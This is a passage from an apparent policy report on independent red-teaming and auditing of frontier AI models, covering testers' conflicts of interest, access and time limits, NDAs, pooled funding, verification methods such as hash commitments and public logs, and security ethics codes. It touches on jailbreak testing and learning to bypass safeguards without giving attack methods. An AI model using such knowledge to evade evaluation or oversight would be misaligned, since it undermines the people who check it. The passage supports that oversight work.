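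A tester may also earn money from a developer for something other than testing. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR reports that the two firms' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest.

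Nothing in that report suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, but similar arrangements have created conflicts of interest in financial auditing. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put the consulting fees at risk too. Readers of Accenture's first assessment should be told how much its other work for Anthropic is worth.

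### Access and time

A report that a model resisted every attack means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. Suppose each independent attempt at a jailbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A tester who makes 200 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of missing it, while one who makes 3,000 has a 5 per cent chance. If both find nothing and neither discloses the number of attempts, readers cannot tell which result is stronger evidence.

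Testers usually describe their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives them full access to those workings, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

Terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box" access are too loose for a disclosure. Brundage and colleagues count seeing the model's written reasoning as grey-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access. A report should therefore list what the testers could see and do, including whether the safeguards were on and whether the testers could retrain the model. It should also list the documents they received,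 because testers without internal test results or details of the safeguards may miss weaknesses that the developer already knows about.

Time is often the tightest limit. According to SecureBio's disclosure on OpenAI's Astra model, OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before release, but SecureBio received four and narrowed its assessment as a result. The disclosure cites AEF-1 as stating that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

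SecureBio's format is worth copying because it gives both the agreed and actual time. Testers can lose days to faulty connections, low query limits, or a model update halfway through. A report that gave only the agreed time would make the test seem more thorough than it was.

In September 2026, NPR reported similar complaints from other testers. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. These are the views of a few people in or close to the field, but SecureBio's figures support the complaint about limited time.

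No such law exists, according to NPR. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. On 29 September 2026, six US companies also voluntarily promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much they can rely on a result. They apply the levels to audits, which can examine a whole company as well as its models, but the idea also suits red-teaming.

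| Level | Typical length | Access to models | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with several versions of the model | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Grey-box, with internal documents and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
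| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | White-box, with checks on hardware and tamper-evident records | Very little, apart from unknown ways to evade the checks |

The last column is the most useful for readers. An auditor at AAL-1 can report that a three-week test found no sign of a particular danger, but cannot rule out that the company hid a more capable model. SecureBio had four days with Astra, less than the typical minimum even for AAL-1.

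Cost explains part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two highest levels are not yet practical.

### NDAs and control of the report

When an NDA limits what a tester can publish, a report can mislead readers even if everything in it is true. Suppose a tester examines a model for dangers in both biology and hacking, finds a serious flaw in biology, and may publish only the hacking results. Readers will see a clean report and assume the tester found nothing else. The tester could correct this without revealing the flaw by adding one sentence stating that an NDA prevents it from discussing some areas it examined.

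Developers and testers usually negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential, so outsiders rarely know which topics are off limits. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, and Brundage and colleagues find it unclear whether those assessors may speak about their work. A tester's other commercial ties can also be undisclosed. Irregular, for example, did not disclose its clients.

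A developer with a veto over publication can mislead the public without changing any report. If it commissions ten tests and blocks the three that found serious flaws, the public sees seven favourable reports, even though all seven testers may have been honest. Readers could suspect that reports were missing only if the published ones disclosed the veto.

The power to delay publication is weaker than other forms of editorial control, but it still matters. If a tester finishes a report before a launch and publishes it a month later, customers can't use it to decide whether to use the model in its first weeks. Disclosing both the completion date and the publication date would show readers that the developer knew about the findings when it released the model.

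Developers have a legitimate reason to see a draft, because testers make mistakes and may include dangerous details by accident. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points, and would keep those responses in the audit's records. A red-teaming report could include a similar, brief record of when the developer received the draft, which changes it requested, and which the tester accepted. If the tester removed details for security, the report could give their general subject.

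Many readers never see the tester's report, only the developer's summary of it in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The developer can choose the most flattering results without misquoting any. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor publicly confirm that such a summary is fair. The simplest safeguard for testers is to insist on a contractual right to say when a summary is unfair.

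### Shares and former jobs

A tester who owns shares in a developer or one of its rivals has a financial interest in the result. A tester with $200,000 of stock in the developer could lose money by reporting a flaw that delays a launch, and one with shares in a rival might be tempted to exaggerate flaws. Readers who didn't know about the shares would assume that an unusually mild or harsh report reflected the evidence.

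Banning everyone with shares would be difficult, because many specialists in advanced AI have worked for a leading company and hold its equity. Former employees can't always sell quickly, since many of these companies are privately owned. A tester may also own a small stake in a developer through a pension without choosing to. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company being audited and require everyone else involved to disclose theirs.

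A former employee who holds no shares in the company may still have trouble judging old colleagues' work. Suppose that two years ago, one of the testers designed the filter now being tested. She may know its weaknesses better than anyone, but she may also avoid attacks that would make her design look careless. Her involvement could improve the test as long as readers know about it and someone else leads the work.

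The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a minimum wait before someone who leaves a developer may audit it. Brundage and colleagues also want a wait before auditors may join a developer they have audited, because a tester hoping for a job there has a reason to be lenient. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, they suggest using recent employees for narrow technical tasks.

Disclosure need not identify individual testers. Staufer and colleagues accept anonymous, aggregated information about testers' backgrounds. For example, a report could state that two of its six testers had worked for the developer within the past three years, which is enough detail for most readers.

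### What developers and testers ask for

The main documents on outside testing tend to differ in ways that match their authors' interests. Testers wrote AEF-1, and academics at four universities wrote *Audit Cards*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has published a report describing its members' practices for third-party assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from testing organisations, universities and policy groups, none of whom lists a leading developer as an employer.

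| Document | Written by | Money and conflicts | Access and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Testers | Disclosure of conflicts, including financial dependence | Enough technical access for the purpose; often at least 20 business days | Disclosure of any constraints |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers | No clause on disclosure | Only the minimum information necessary | Confidentiality agreements |
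| Staufer and colleagues | Academics | Questions on pay, financial interests and past relationships | Questions on access, computing power, staff and time | Questions on NDAs and redactions |
| Brundage and colleagues | Testers, academics and policy groups | Disclosure, limits on shares and cooling-off periods | Deeper and longer at higher assurance levels | A public summary that the auditor confirms is fair |

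The developers' report requires much more of testers on secrecy than on disclosure. Testers must show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive it, but the report has no clause on disclosing who paid or who controlled the text. The report supports independent judgement and openness about a test's limitations, so the developers could add such a clause without contradicting its principles.

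Brundage and colleagues also disagree with the Frontier Model Forum about who counts as independent. Under the Forum's report, a company's own staff can do some of the open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors insufficiently independent on their own. An assessment described as "independent" may therefore have been done by the company's own staff, so it is worth checking who employed the assessors.

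Testers have interests too. AEF-1 calls for developers to give testers more time and access, which would improve tests and also bring testers more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who belong to organisations that could carry out the audits it recommends. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote it and the two academic papers on disclosure and access, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement between separate groups would.

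*Audit Cards* has the most detailed list of questions. It covers NDAs, redactions and reviewers' relationships with the developer, but has no direct question about whether the developer could delay or veto the report. A code based on it should add one.

Governments have concentrated on technique. *Best Practice* is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It covers automated evaluations but not red-teaming. Evaluators who follow it document each change they make to a test and how the change affects the results, which helps others judge the method. The guide has no section on funding or conflicts of interest.

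Broader rules have similar gaps. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks, and found that eight required or recommended disclosures about the integrity of the process. Only two required or recommended disclosing testers' access and resources.

### The case for confidentiality

Deep access can expose trade secrets and weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its design, and that someone who studies its safeguards learns how to bypass them. A tester who works for several developers could also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Confidentiality can make a test more thorough, because a developer that trusts its testers to keep quiet can show them more.

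Testers also need to keep some things secret. If they publish their questions, a developer could train a model to pass the test without making it safer. The developer may still learn the questions when the test is run, and companies often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on them.

These arguments justify keeping information about the model and the test private, but they are much weaker for information about the relationship between the tester and the developer. Attackers gain nothing from learning that a developer paid for the work, allowed four days for it and could veto the report. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that the exact scope of an audit may have to stay confidential, but that readers need to know who did it, when and how. They add that legitimate secrets explain only part of what current reports leave out. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing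 agreements, which suggests that contract terms can be made public without much harm.

Exact fees are harder to disclose, because competitors could use them to undercut a tester. A percentage range, such as "between 10 and 25 per cent of our income", would give readers most of the information they need.

A trusted outsider can check information about the model itself that the developer keeps secret. METR once reviewed the full version of a developer's safety document and reported on whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. This works only if readers trust METR, so they need to know its ties to the developer.

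The strongest practical objection to disclosure is that a developer can hire a tester who doesn't insist on it. A single tester with a strict pledge may then lose work without making the public any better informed. Shared terms would reduce this risk, because a developer would gain less by changing testers. Thorough reporting also takes time, which is a burden for a small team with only four days to test. A standard one-page form, filled in mostly from the contract, would keep that burden small.

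### Paying testers from a common fund

Disclosing a conflict of interest informs readers of it but does not remove it. Pooled funding is meant to remove part of the conflict by separating the tester's income from the developer under test. Brundage and colleagues mention several versions, including pools run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry.

Suppose six developers each pay $1 million a year into a fund that buys one test of each developer. A developer pays the same whether its tester finds nothing or a dozen serious flaws, and it can't punish a harsh report by cancelling the fee. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would pay its bounties in a similar way.

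Insurers could also pay. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, because a test that is too lenient could cost it money later. Brundage and colleagues think this idea merits particular attention. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an underwriting standard for AI and could benefit from the idea. The group acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well any of these alternatives work, and recommends research before choosing one, with progress by the end of 2026.

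If developers run the fund together, they could favour testers who cause them little trouble. A regulator would have less reason to do this but might be slow to pay for urgent work. Uninvited testers could miss out on funding unless the fund accepts applications from individuals.

Testers also depend on developers for more than money, including the free computing power and unreleased models that METR's disclosure concerned. A developer could still withhold both from a tester with a generous grant from the fund. To prevent this, the fund would have to choose the testers itself, and its members would have to agree in advance to give them access.

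## Whether outsiders can verify the pledges

Outsiders have only a tester's word about its funding or access until someone checks the statement against a contract or a bank record. Other pledges also rely, to varying degrees, on the word of whoever made them. How well an outsider can check a pledge depends on what evidence it leaves and who holds it.

### What evidence each pledge leaves

Outsiders can check whether a tester kept a pledge to publish a flaw within 90 days only if they know when the 90 days began. If the tester never announced that it had reported a flaw, the deadline can pass without outsiders noticing.

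When a tester pledges to tell the developer privately first, the evidence is in their private messages. The developer knows whether the tester kept the pledge, but the public doesn't, and the developer may prefer not to say. For example, a company that ignored a warning for three months has little reason to confirm that it received the warning.

Whoever kept the logs holds most of the evidence about conduct during a test. When an uninvited tester uses an ordinary account, the developer's servers process every message and may keep a record. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a different arrangement for contracted testing, in which nobody logs or retains outside evaluators' inputs and outputs unless the evaluators agree to share them. This protects the evaluators' methods, but the developer can't check afterwards whether they stayed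 within the agreed scope.

Pledges never to do something, such as threaten anyone, sell a flaw or keep a forbidden copy, are the hardest to check because honoring them produces no event that anyone could record. If a tester does make a threat, the developer who receives it is a witness, but the only outside witness to a secret sale is the buyer, who is unlikely to complain.

A pledge must also be specific enough for outsiders to tell whether it has been broken. Transluce describes what it "will generally" do, so a single departure would not show a breach. If Mindgard published a flaw on day 60, it would be late under its 30-day clause and early under its 90-day clause. FAR.AI's promise about GPT-5 has no date, so nobody could show that it had been broken.

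### What outsiders found when they checked developers' pledges

AI developers have made voluntary pledges for several years, and some were easy to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises to the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises these as three outcomes for the companies to achieve. Among other things, the companies promised that by 10 February 2025 they would adopt a policy for evaluating severe risks from their most advanced models.

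The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, compared what each company had published with the components of the pledge and graded the results in a public tracker. Ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the better policies set vague thresholds for when a risk became unacceptable.

The grades are one campaigning group's judgement, mostly of written policies. A company could earn a good grade for a policy its staff ignored, or a poor one despite careful work it kept private. The count of ten is more reliable than the grades, although someone still had to decide what fulfilled each component.

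The situation later improved, at least on paper. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had joined by December 2025, and twelve companies had published policies. The twelve include Meta and xAI but not Mistral, all three of which the Midas Project had named among those falling short.

Companies can also weaken a pledge after keeping it for a while. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company an overall grade above C+ and concluded that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

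Catching such a change requires the old text. Anthropic has a public version history for its HackerOne terms, so a reader can see which rules applied on the day of a test. Testers could easily do the same for their codes and add a reason for each change.

Some reviews check less than their titles suggest. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated companies on the AI Elections Accord using the companies' own responses and the pages linked in them. The researchers assumed good faith and did not verify the claims independently. Such ratings measure how fully a company reported, which may be quite different from what it did.

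This record applies only partly to testers. Large companies made the Seoul pledge in front of two governments, and it concerned documents that anyone could look for. Most still failed to keep all of it, so signing a code is weak evidence that a tester will keep it. But the figure of ten in sixteen doesn't show how often testers break their pledges, because developers face commercial pressures that testers mostly don't, and testers have other temptations. A similar tracker for testers could start with AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish a policy on vulnerabilities. Anyone could check whether each adopter has published one.

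### Why hearing no complaint proves little

Keeping the pledge against extortion produces no document that outsiders can check, so they tend to rely on the absence of complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 testers (5 per cent) extort a developer, that 20 per cent of victims complain, and that nobody complains about the honest testers. Then 990 testers have no complaint against them, and 40 of those are extortionists. The absence of a complaint lowers the estimated chance that a tester is an extortionist only from 5 per cent to about 4 per cent.

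If victims spoke up 90 per cent of the time, 45 of the 50 extortionists would attract a complaint. Only five of the remaining 955 testers, or about 0.5 per cent, would be extortionists. A lack of complaints would then be much stronger evidence that a tester is not an extortionist, purely because victims are more willing to talk.

Nobody knows the real reporting rate, but it is probably low, because a developer that complains has to admit that its model had a serious flaw, and perhaps that it paid. Uber, for example, kept its 2016 break-in secret until a new chief executive learned of it.

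A long clean record helps somewhat. If an extortionist threatened ten developers and each independently had a 20 per cent chance of speaking up, the chance that all ten stayed quiet would be about 11 per cent, and the estimate would fall to about 0.6 per cent. But a sensible extortionist would threaten only the developers with the most to hide.

Complaints can mislead too. If 1 per cent of honest testers were falsely accused, about ten of the 1,000 testers would face a true complaint and nine or ten a false one. To an outsider, a complaint would then be only slightly more likely to be true than false. The dispute between Kraken and CertiK shows how hard it is to settle such a case from the two sides' statements. Honest testers therefore need records to clear themselves as much as developers need them to expose dishonest testers.

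### Public logs of reports and deadlines

The simplest record is a public log like the one Project Zero started in its July 2025 trial. The tester lists each report and its deadline soon after contacting the developer, and updates the entry when the developer fixes the flaw or the deadline passes.

Willis presented the trial mainly as a way to get fixes to users faster. A supplier may finish a fix weeks before the companies that build on its product pass it on, and with an early notice, those companies know to expect it. He acknowledged that the notices could bring unwelcome attention to vendors that have no such companies to warn. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the change. The log also lets outsiders check Project Zero itself.

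On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed more than 40 flaws still within their deadlines and six that were still unfixed after theirs. Readers can check whether Project Zero has released the details of each of the six, as its policy requires. Five of them concern Google's own products, Pixel phones or Android, and the two oldest were more than four months overdue. Their inclusion makes the rest of the log more believable, because a team that wanted to flatter its employer would have left them out.

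The log also gives the time each vendor took to fix a flaw. One FreeType flaw took less than a day, and three others took 94, 95 and 101 days. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* had a column for whether the vendor had asked for a grace period, but the 2026 version has none. A reader therefore can't tell from the newer log alone whether the three late fixes had an agreed extension.

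A log's main weakness is that the tester decides what goes into it. A tester bargaining with a developer over a flaw would leave that flaw out. False entries are riskier for the tester than omissions, because the developer named in one can object. The tester could also alter old entries, so the log is much better evidence if a web archive or another outside party regularly saves a copy.

A public log of reports works well for uninvited testers of released models, because attackers learn almost nothing from an entry recording a reported jailbreak in a popular chatbot. They already assume that jailbreaks exist. A contracted tester's NDA may forbid naming the developer, in which case nobody can contradict the entry. The tester could still publish the number of confidential reports it made each quarter and add the developers' names when the contract allows.

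### Hash commitments

A tester can prove what a report contained without showing it to anyone until later. The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. One standard function, SHA-256, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to find two files with the same one. The tester proceeds as follows:

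1. Write the report and add a long random string to it.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the whole file and publish it somewhere that an outside party will record the date.
3. When the embargo ends, publish the file, including the random string.
4. Let anyone compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the earlier one.

If the report's hash matches the published one, the report existed in exactly this form by the date the hash appeared. The tester can't have afterwards raised the severity, added a warning or claimed someone else's discovery as its own.

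The random string prevents anyone from guessing the report's contents and checking the guess against the hash. Suppose a short report contains only a model's name, a type of harm and a success rate, with a million plausible combinations. Without the string, a computer could hash them all within seconds and find the match, ending the embargo early. With 128 random bits added, the guesser would also have to try about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible strings for each combination.

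Anthropic keeps a large ledger of this kind for the flaws its models find in other people's software. Each entry is a hash made with SHA-3-512, a newer function that produces a longer code. Anthropic had listed 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the hashed file includes the project, the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a separate hash of the demonstration. It doesn't mention a random string, but that much technical text would be very hard to guess anyway.

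The ledger discloses each entry's details in stages. Before the maintainer hears about a flaw, the public sees only the hash and a date. The ledger adds the status and severity once the report has been sent, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the embargo ends.

The hashed file also preserves the early severity ratings from Claude and any outside firm that had reviewed the flaw. From January 2027, when a lower rating will delay publication by 15 days, readers will be able to see whether the flaw was first rated "high".

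The ledger is less reliable on dates. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date the hash was computed or listed. Only an outside copy can prove when a hash was public. Anthropic launched the dashboard on 22 May 2026, and the next day a reader quoted its count of 1,596 disclosed flaws on a public security mailing list. Anthropic can't alter that message. If someone posted the list of hashes in the same way, the post would prove that the hashes were public by that date.

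Hashes can't show that the ledger is complete. The ledger covers findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, out of the 37,966 candidates its models had produced by November. Many of the rest may be false alarms, but an outsider can't tell which. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity tested the ledger about three weeks after its launch by looking for a flaw he already knew about in the operating system FreeBSD. It was missing from the ledger, although it was the only flaw with a public identifier in Anthropic's first announcement of the project. It was on the dashboard by November.

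Garrity also calculated from the ledger's dates that ten findings were already past the 90-day limit and another 168 would reach it within a month. In several cases a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, perhaps because someone else had found the flaw first. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone could repeat his checks.

Without further rules, a dishonest tester could commit to both a report that a model is safe and a report that it is dangerous, then reveal whichever proved convenient. Anthropic reduces this risk by never removing a hash from its ledger. If it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry instead. In November, three of its totals fell because it had found many duplicates, and it explained the correction on the same site. A tester's code should also ban removal and set a deadline for the tester to reveal or explain every hash.

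Revealing the whole file would be irresponsible for a weapons-related jailbreak, but the tester can split it into two files with separate hashes. The tester publishes the first, which lists the model, the dates, the type of harm and the success rate. The second contains the prompts and outputs, and the tester shows it only to a government body or a trusted specialist. Readers then have to trust whoever opened the second file, but they no longer depend on the tester alone.

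A published hash of a report doesn't prove that anyone told the developer. A tester could publish the hash on the day they found a flaw, tell the developer nothing for 90 days, and then release the genuine report.

### Coordinators and countersignatures

A neutral coordinator can make sure the developer knows about a finding, rather than taking the tester's word for it. The tester sends the full report to the coordinator, who records the date, forwards the report to the developer and keeps a copy until the embargo ends. CERT/CC already does most of this for software.

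A coordinator that also controls the publication date makes extortion harder, because the tester can't offer to delay publication in exchange for payment. The tester could still threaten to leak the details, but would be the obvious suspect if the details became public.

The coordinator sees only the reports that testers send, so it can't detect a tester who bargains with the developer before reporting. It also becomes a target for thieves. A tester could leave an encrypted copy with the coordinator and give the key to a second organisation, so that a thief would have to break into both. But the coordinator would then have to get the key before it could read an urgent report, so this arrangement suits records kept for later disputes better than flaws that several developers must fix at once.

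Testers can also prove that they notified the developer by getting a countersignature. The developer signs a receipt with the report's hash, arrival date and planned publication date. If the signature is digital, anyone can check that the receipt came from the developer and hasn't been changed. The tester can publish the receipt immediately without revealing the flaw, and once the report is public, readers can confirm that it is the one the developer received. Kraken and CertiK might have argued less about the first report if both had signed for its contents.

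The developer can refuse to sign a receipt, and proof matters most with companies that ignore reports. SpaceXAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper showed that a message had arrived, but not that anyone had read it. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how often a willing reporter gets an answer. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of its 5,087 reports, or 71 per cent. Many of the maintainers who hadn't were probably overworked, and the figures are Anthropic's own count. A tester whose developer doesn't sign within a week or so should send the report to a coordinator, whose record can replace the missing receipt.

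A countersignature is good evidence when the two parties' interests conflict, but it is of little use against extortion, because a tester and a developer that has paid for silence would both want to hide the same thing. The developer would still sign a statement that the tester made no demands. Uber and the hackers who stole its data both signed an NDA that left out the theft.

### Publishing contract terms

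The contract is the best evidence for checking pledges on funding, access and editorial control. A tester can remove prices and technical details and publish the clauses on pay, scope, time allowed, data retention and approval of the final text. Readers can then compare these clauses with the disclosures in the report. They would find a contradiction, for example, if the report described the tester as free to publish but the contract gave the developer a veto.

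Published terms can also reveal limits that a tester's code of conduct doesn't mention. Anthropic's HackerOne terms give it full rights to use the data in a report, including sharing details with third parties to address the flaw. Someone who reads only a tester's promise to keep findings confidential would not know that the developer could pass them on.

A contract shows what the two sides agreed to, but they may not have followed it, and they may have a second agreement that they don't publish. Most testers would need the developer's consent to release the terms and should ask for it before signing, while they can still decline. Testers who work from ordinary accounts don't need consent, because the terms that bind them are already public.

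### An outside audit of the tester's records

An auditor can examine evidence that would be dangerous or unlawful to publish. The tester first provides a full list of its tests, the flaws it found and the payments it received. The auditor checks the list against bank statements, invoices and model-usage bills to see whether anything is missing. It then chooses a sample of tests and reads the contracts, logs and correspondence for each. It should also contact the developers involved, since the tester's files contain only the tester's account of events. Finally, it publishes how many cases it examined, which pledges it checked and how many breaches it found.

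An auditor's chance of catching a broken pledge depends heavily on how many tests the auditor samples. Suppose a tester carried out 60 tests in a year and broke a pledge in three of them. An auditor who picks ten tests at random has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. With 30 tests, the chance rises to 88 per cent. The auditor must choose the sample, because the chance could be close to zero if the tester chose it.

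Audits work particularly well for containment, because computers record their settings and connections automatically. An auditor at Irregular could have checked whether the test machines had internet access without having to judge whether each simulated attack was legitimate.

Auditors cannot fully verify some other pledges. A threat made by telephone would not appear in any file, although an unexplained payment or a sudden change of publication date might raise suspicion. An auditor can confirm that a tester ran its deletion procedure, but not that nobody kept a private copy.

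The tester would normally pay the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as a developer paying a tester. An NDA may also bar the tester from showing its files to an auditor, so future contracts need an exception for audits. The published result should state how thorough the audit was, perhaps using a scale like the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for developers. An independent researcher may find a full audit too expensive and too intrusive, and would do better to use a coordinator.

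### Protected channels for staff and victims

When the only evidence of a breach is what people remember, outsiders can learn of it only if someone is willing to report it. A protected channel gives staff and developers a named person outside the testing organisation to report to. It needs written exceptions in employment contracts and NDAs, a promise to keep the reporter's name private, and a rule against punishing anyone who reports in good faith.

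Staff are valuable witnesses because they may know about threats that the victim wants to hide. In the invented example, if colleagues reported half of all cases, independently of the 20 per cent that victims report, the two groups together would expose 60 per cent. That would leave 970 testers with no complaint against them, of whom 20, or about 2 per cent instead of 4, would be extortionists.

Confidentiality removes one of developers' main reasons for silence, since a company could report a threat without announcing that its model had a flaw. The channel would work better still if its operator also asked every developer on the tester's client list, once a year, whether the tester had made its handling of a flaw depend on receiving a benefit. A "no" is better evidence than silence, because a developer that is hiding something would have to lie instead of keeping quiet. The operator could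 then publish how many developers it asked and how they answered, without naming anyone.

Some developers would still lie, especially those that had paid for silence. The operator would need a fair way to handle accusations, because a false one could ruin a small tester. A researcher who works alone has no colleagues who could report misconduct, and an uninvited tester has no client list, so the channel depends entirely on developers coming forward in these cases.

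### Which methods suit which pledges

A log and a countersigned hash take little effort and answer most of outsiders' questions about disclosure pledges, with a coordinator as the fallback when the developer doesn't respond. No method is as easy for pledges against extortion and secret sales, where a yearly round of questions to clients and an audit of payments are probably the best available. In the table, "strong" means the method would usually expose a breach if the tester used it properly, "partial" means it might, and a dash means it adds little or nothing.

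| Pledge | Public log | Hash | Coordinator | Countersignature | Contract terms | Audit | Protected channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer first | Partial | – | Strong | Strong | – | Strong | Partial |
| Publish by the deadline | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | – | Strong | Partial |
| Report the flaw accurately, without later changes | – | Strong | Strong | Strong | – | Partial | Partial |
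| Stay in scope and keep tests isolated | – | – | – | – | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Delete dangerous outputs and copied data | – | – | – | – | – | Partial | Partial |
| Disclose funding, access and editorial control | – | – | – | – | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Never extort or accept money for silence | Partial | – | Partial | – | – | Partial | Partial |
| Never sell a flaw to a third party | – | – | – | – | – | Partial | Partial |

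## Comparison with professional ethics codes in security research

Even with good evidence that a tester broke a pledge, someone has to decide the case and impose a penalty. AI testers who write their own codes mostly risk their reputations if they break them. Some older codes in computer security have a professional body that can hear complaints and withdraw a certificate or membership, while others offer only guidance.

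### ISC2 and its certified members

ISC2 certifies security professionals, who must commit to its Code of Ethics to become and remain certified. The code has four short rules, called canons, which require members to protect society and the common good, act honestly and legally, give competent service to their principals (employers and clients), and protect the profession. *The ISC2 code of ethics* (Peters, 2025) states that when two canons conflict, the one higher on the list takes precedence. A tester who finds a danger to the public would therefore put the public before a client.

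The canons contain no specific rules on permission or disclosure, but ISC2's guidance fills some of the gap. Members should observe their contracts, avoid conflicts of interest, and avoid "raising unnecessary alarms or giving unwarranted comfort". An AI tester could give unwarranted comfort by calling a model safe after four days of testing.

In February 2026 ISC2 added more detail in its *Code of Professional Conduct*. Professionals should use privileged access only for authorised and legal purposes, stay out of data beyond their role, disclose conflicts of interest and report vulnerabilities. The suggested reporting channels include an ethics hotline and the human resources department, which presuppose an employer. The passage on AI concerns organisations that adopt the technology and gives no rules for attacking a model. ISC2's *NEW! Code of Professional Conduct* describes the code as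 applicable to everyone in cybersecurity, certified or not, but ISC2 can withdraw certification only from people who hold it.

*Sec Ops and Administration*, a set of study notes from about 2024, reproduces ISC2's procedure, which restricts complaints about a member to people who claim that the behaviour injured them. Any member of the public may complain under the first two canons, but only principals may complain about poor service, and only fellow professionals about damage to the profession.

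Anyone who files an ethics complaint with ISC2 must submit a sworn statement with evidence. ISC2's ethics committee has no investigators and cannot compel anyone to testify. If the facts remain in dispute, it gives the accused member the benefit of the doubt. The committee recommends the mildest action that fits its findings, and the board then makes the final decision, which can include revoking the member's certification.

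ISC2's complaint procedure would work against a tester who sends a threatening email, since the victim has the evidence. It would rarely expose a secret sale of a jailbreak, because outsiders would have no evidence to attach to a sworn statement. ISC2 members must report breaches they observe, and may break the code themselves if they don't, yet the board wrote in the procedure that it does not "expect, invite, solicit, or encourage such complaints". GIAC, another certification body, accepts complaints from any member of the public through a web form.

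### ACM and the public good

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, addresses its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct to all computing professionals, including students, but can discipline only its members (ACM, 2018).

The code is unusually open to uninvited testing. Principle 2.8, as reproduced on a course site at SFU, a Canadian university, permits access to computing resources "only when authorized or when compelled by the public good". A tester who breaks a developer's terms of service to investigate a serious danger could rely on the public-good condition. However, it is not a defence in court, and a tester who invokes it can expect others to disagree about what the public good required.

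ACM treats offering or accepting a bribe as a violation, and asks professionals to be open about conflicts of interest and to honour their commitments. The point about commitments could give a voluntary pledge some outside backing. If an ACM member publicly pledged never to sell a flaw and then sold one, a complaint could cite the broken commitment as well as the sale.

Under ACM's enforcement procedures as of August 2022, a complainant normally has 180 days from the alleged violation to file a complaint. The chair of the ethics committee can accept a late complaint, decline to pursue a complaint, or start a case without one. If the case goes ahead, ACM staff or committee members may interview witnesses and read documents, and they aim to finish within six months. Remedies range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, with bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals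 in between.

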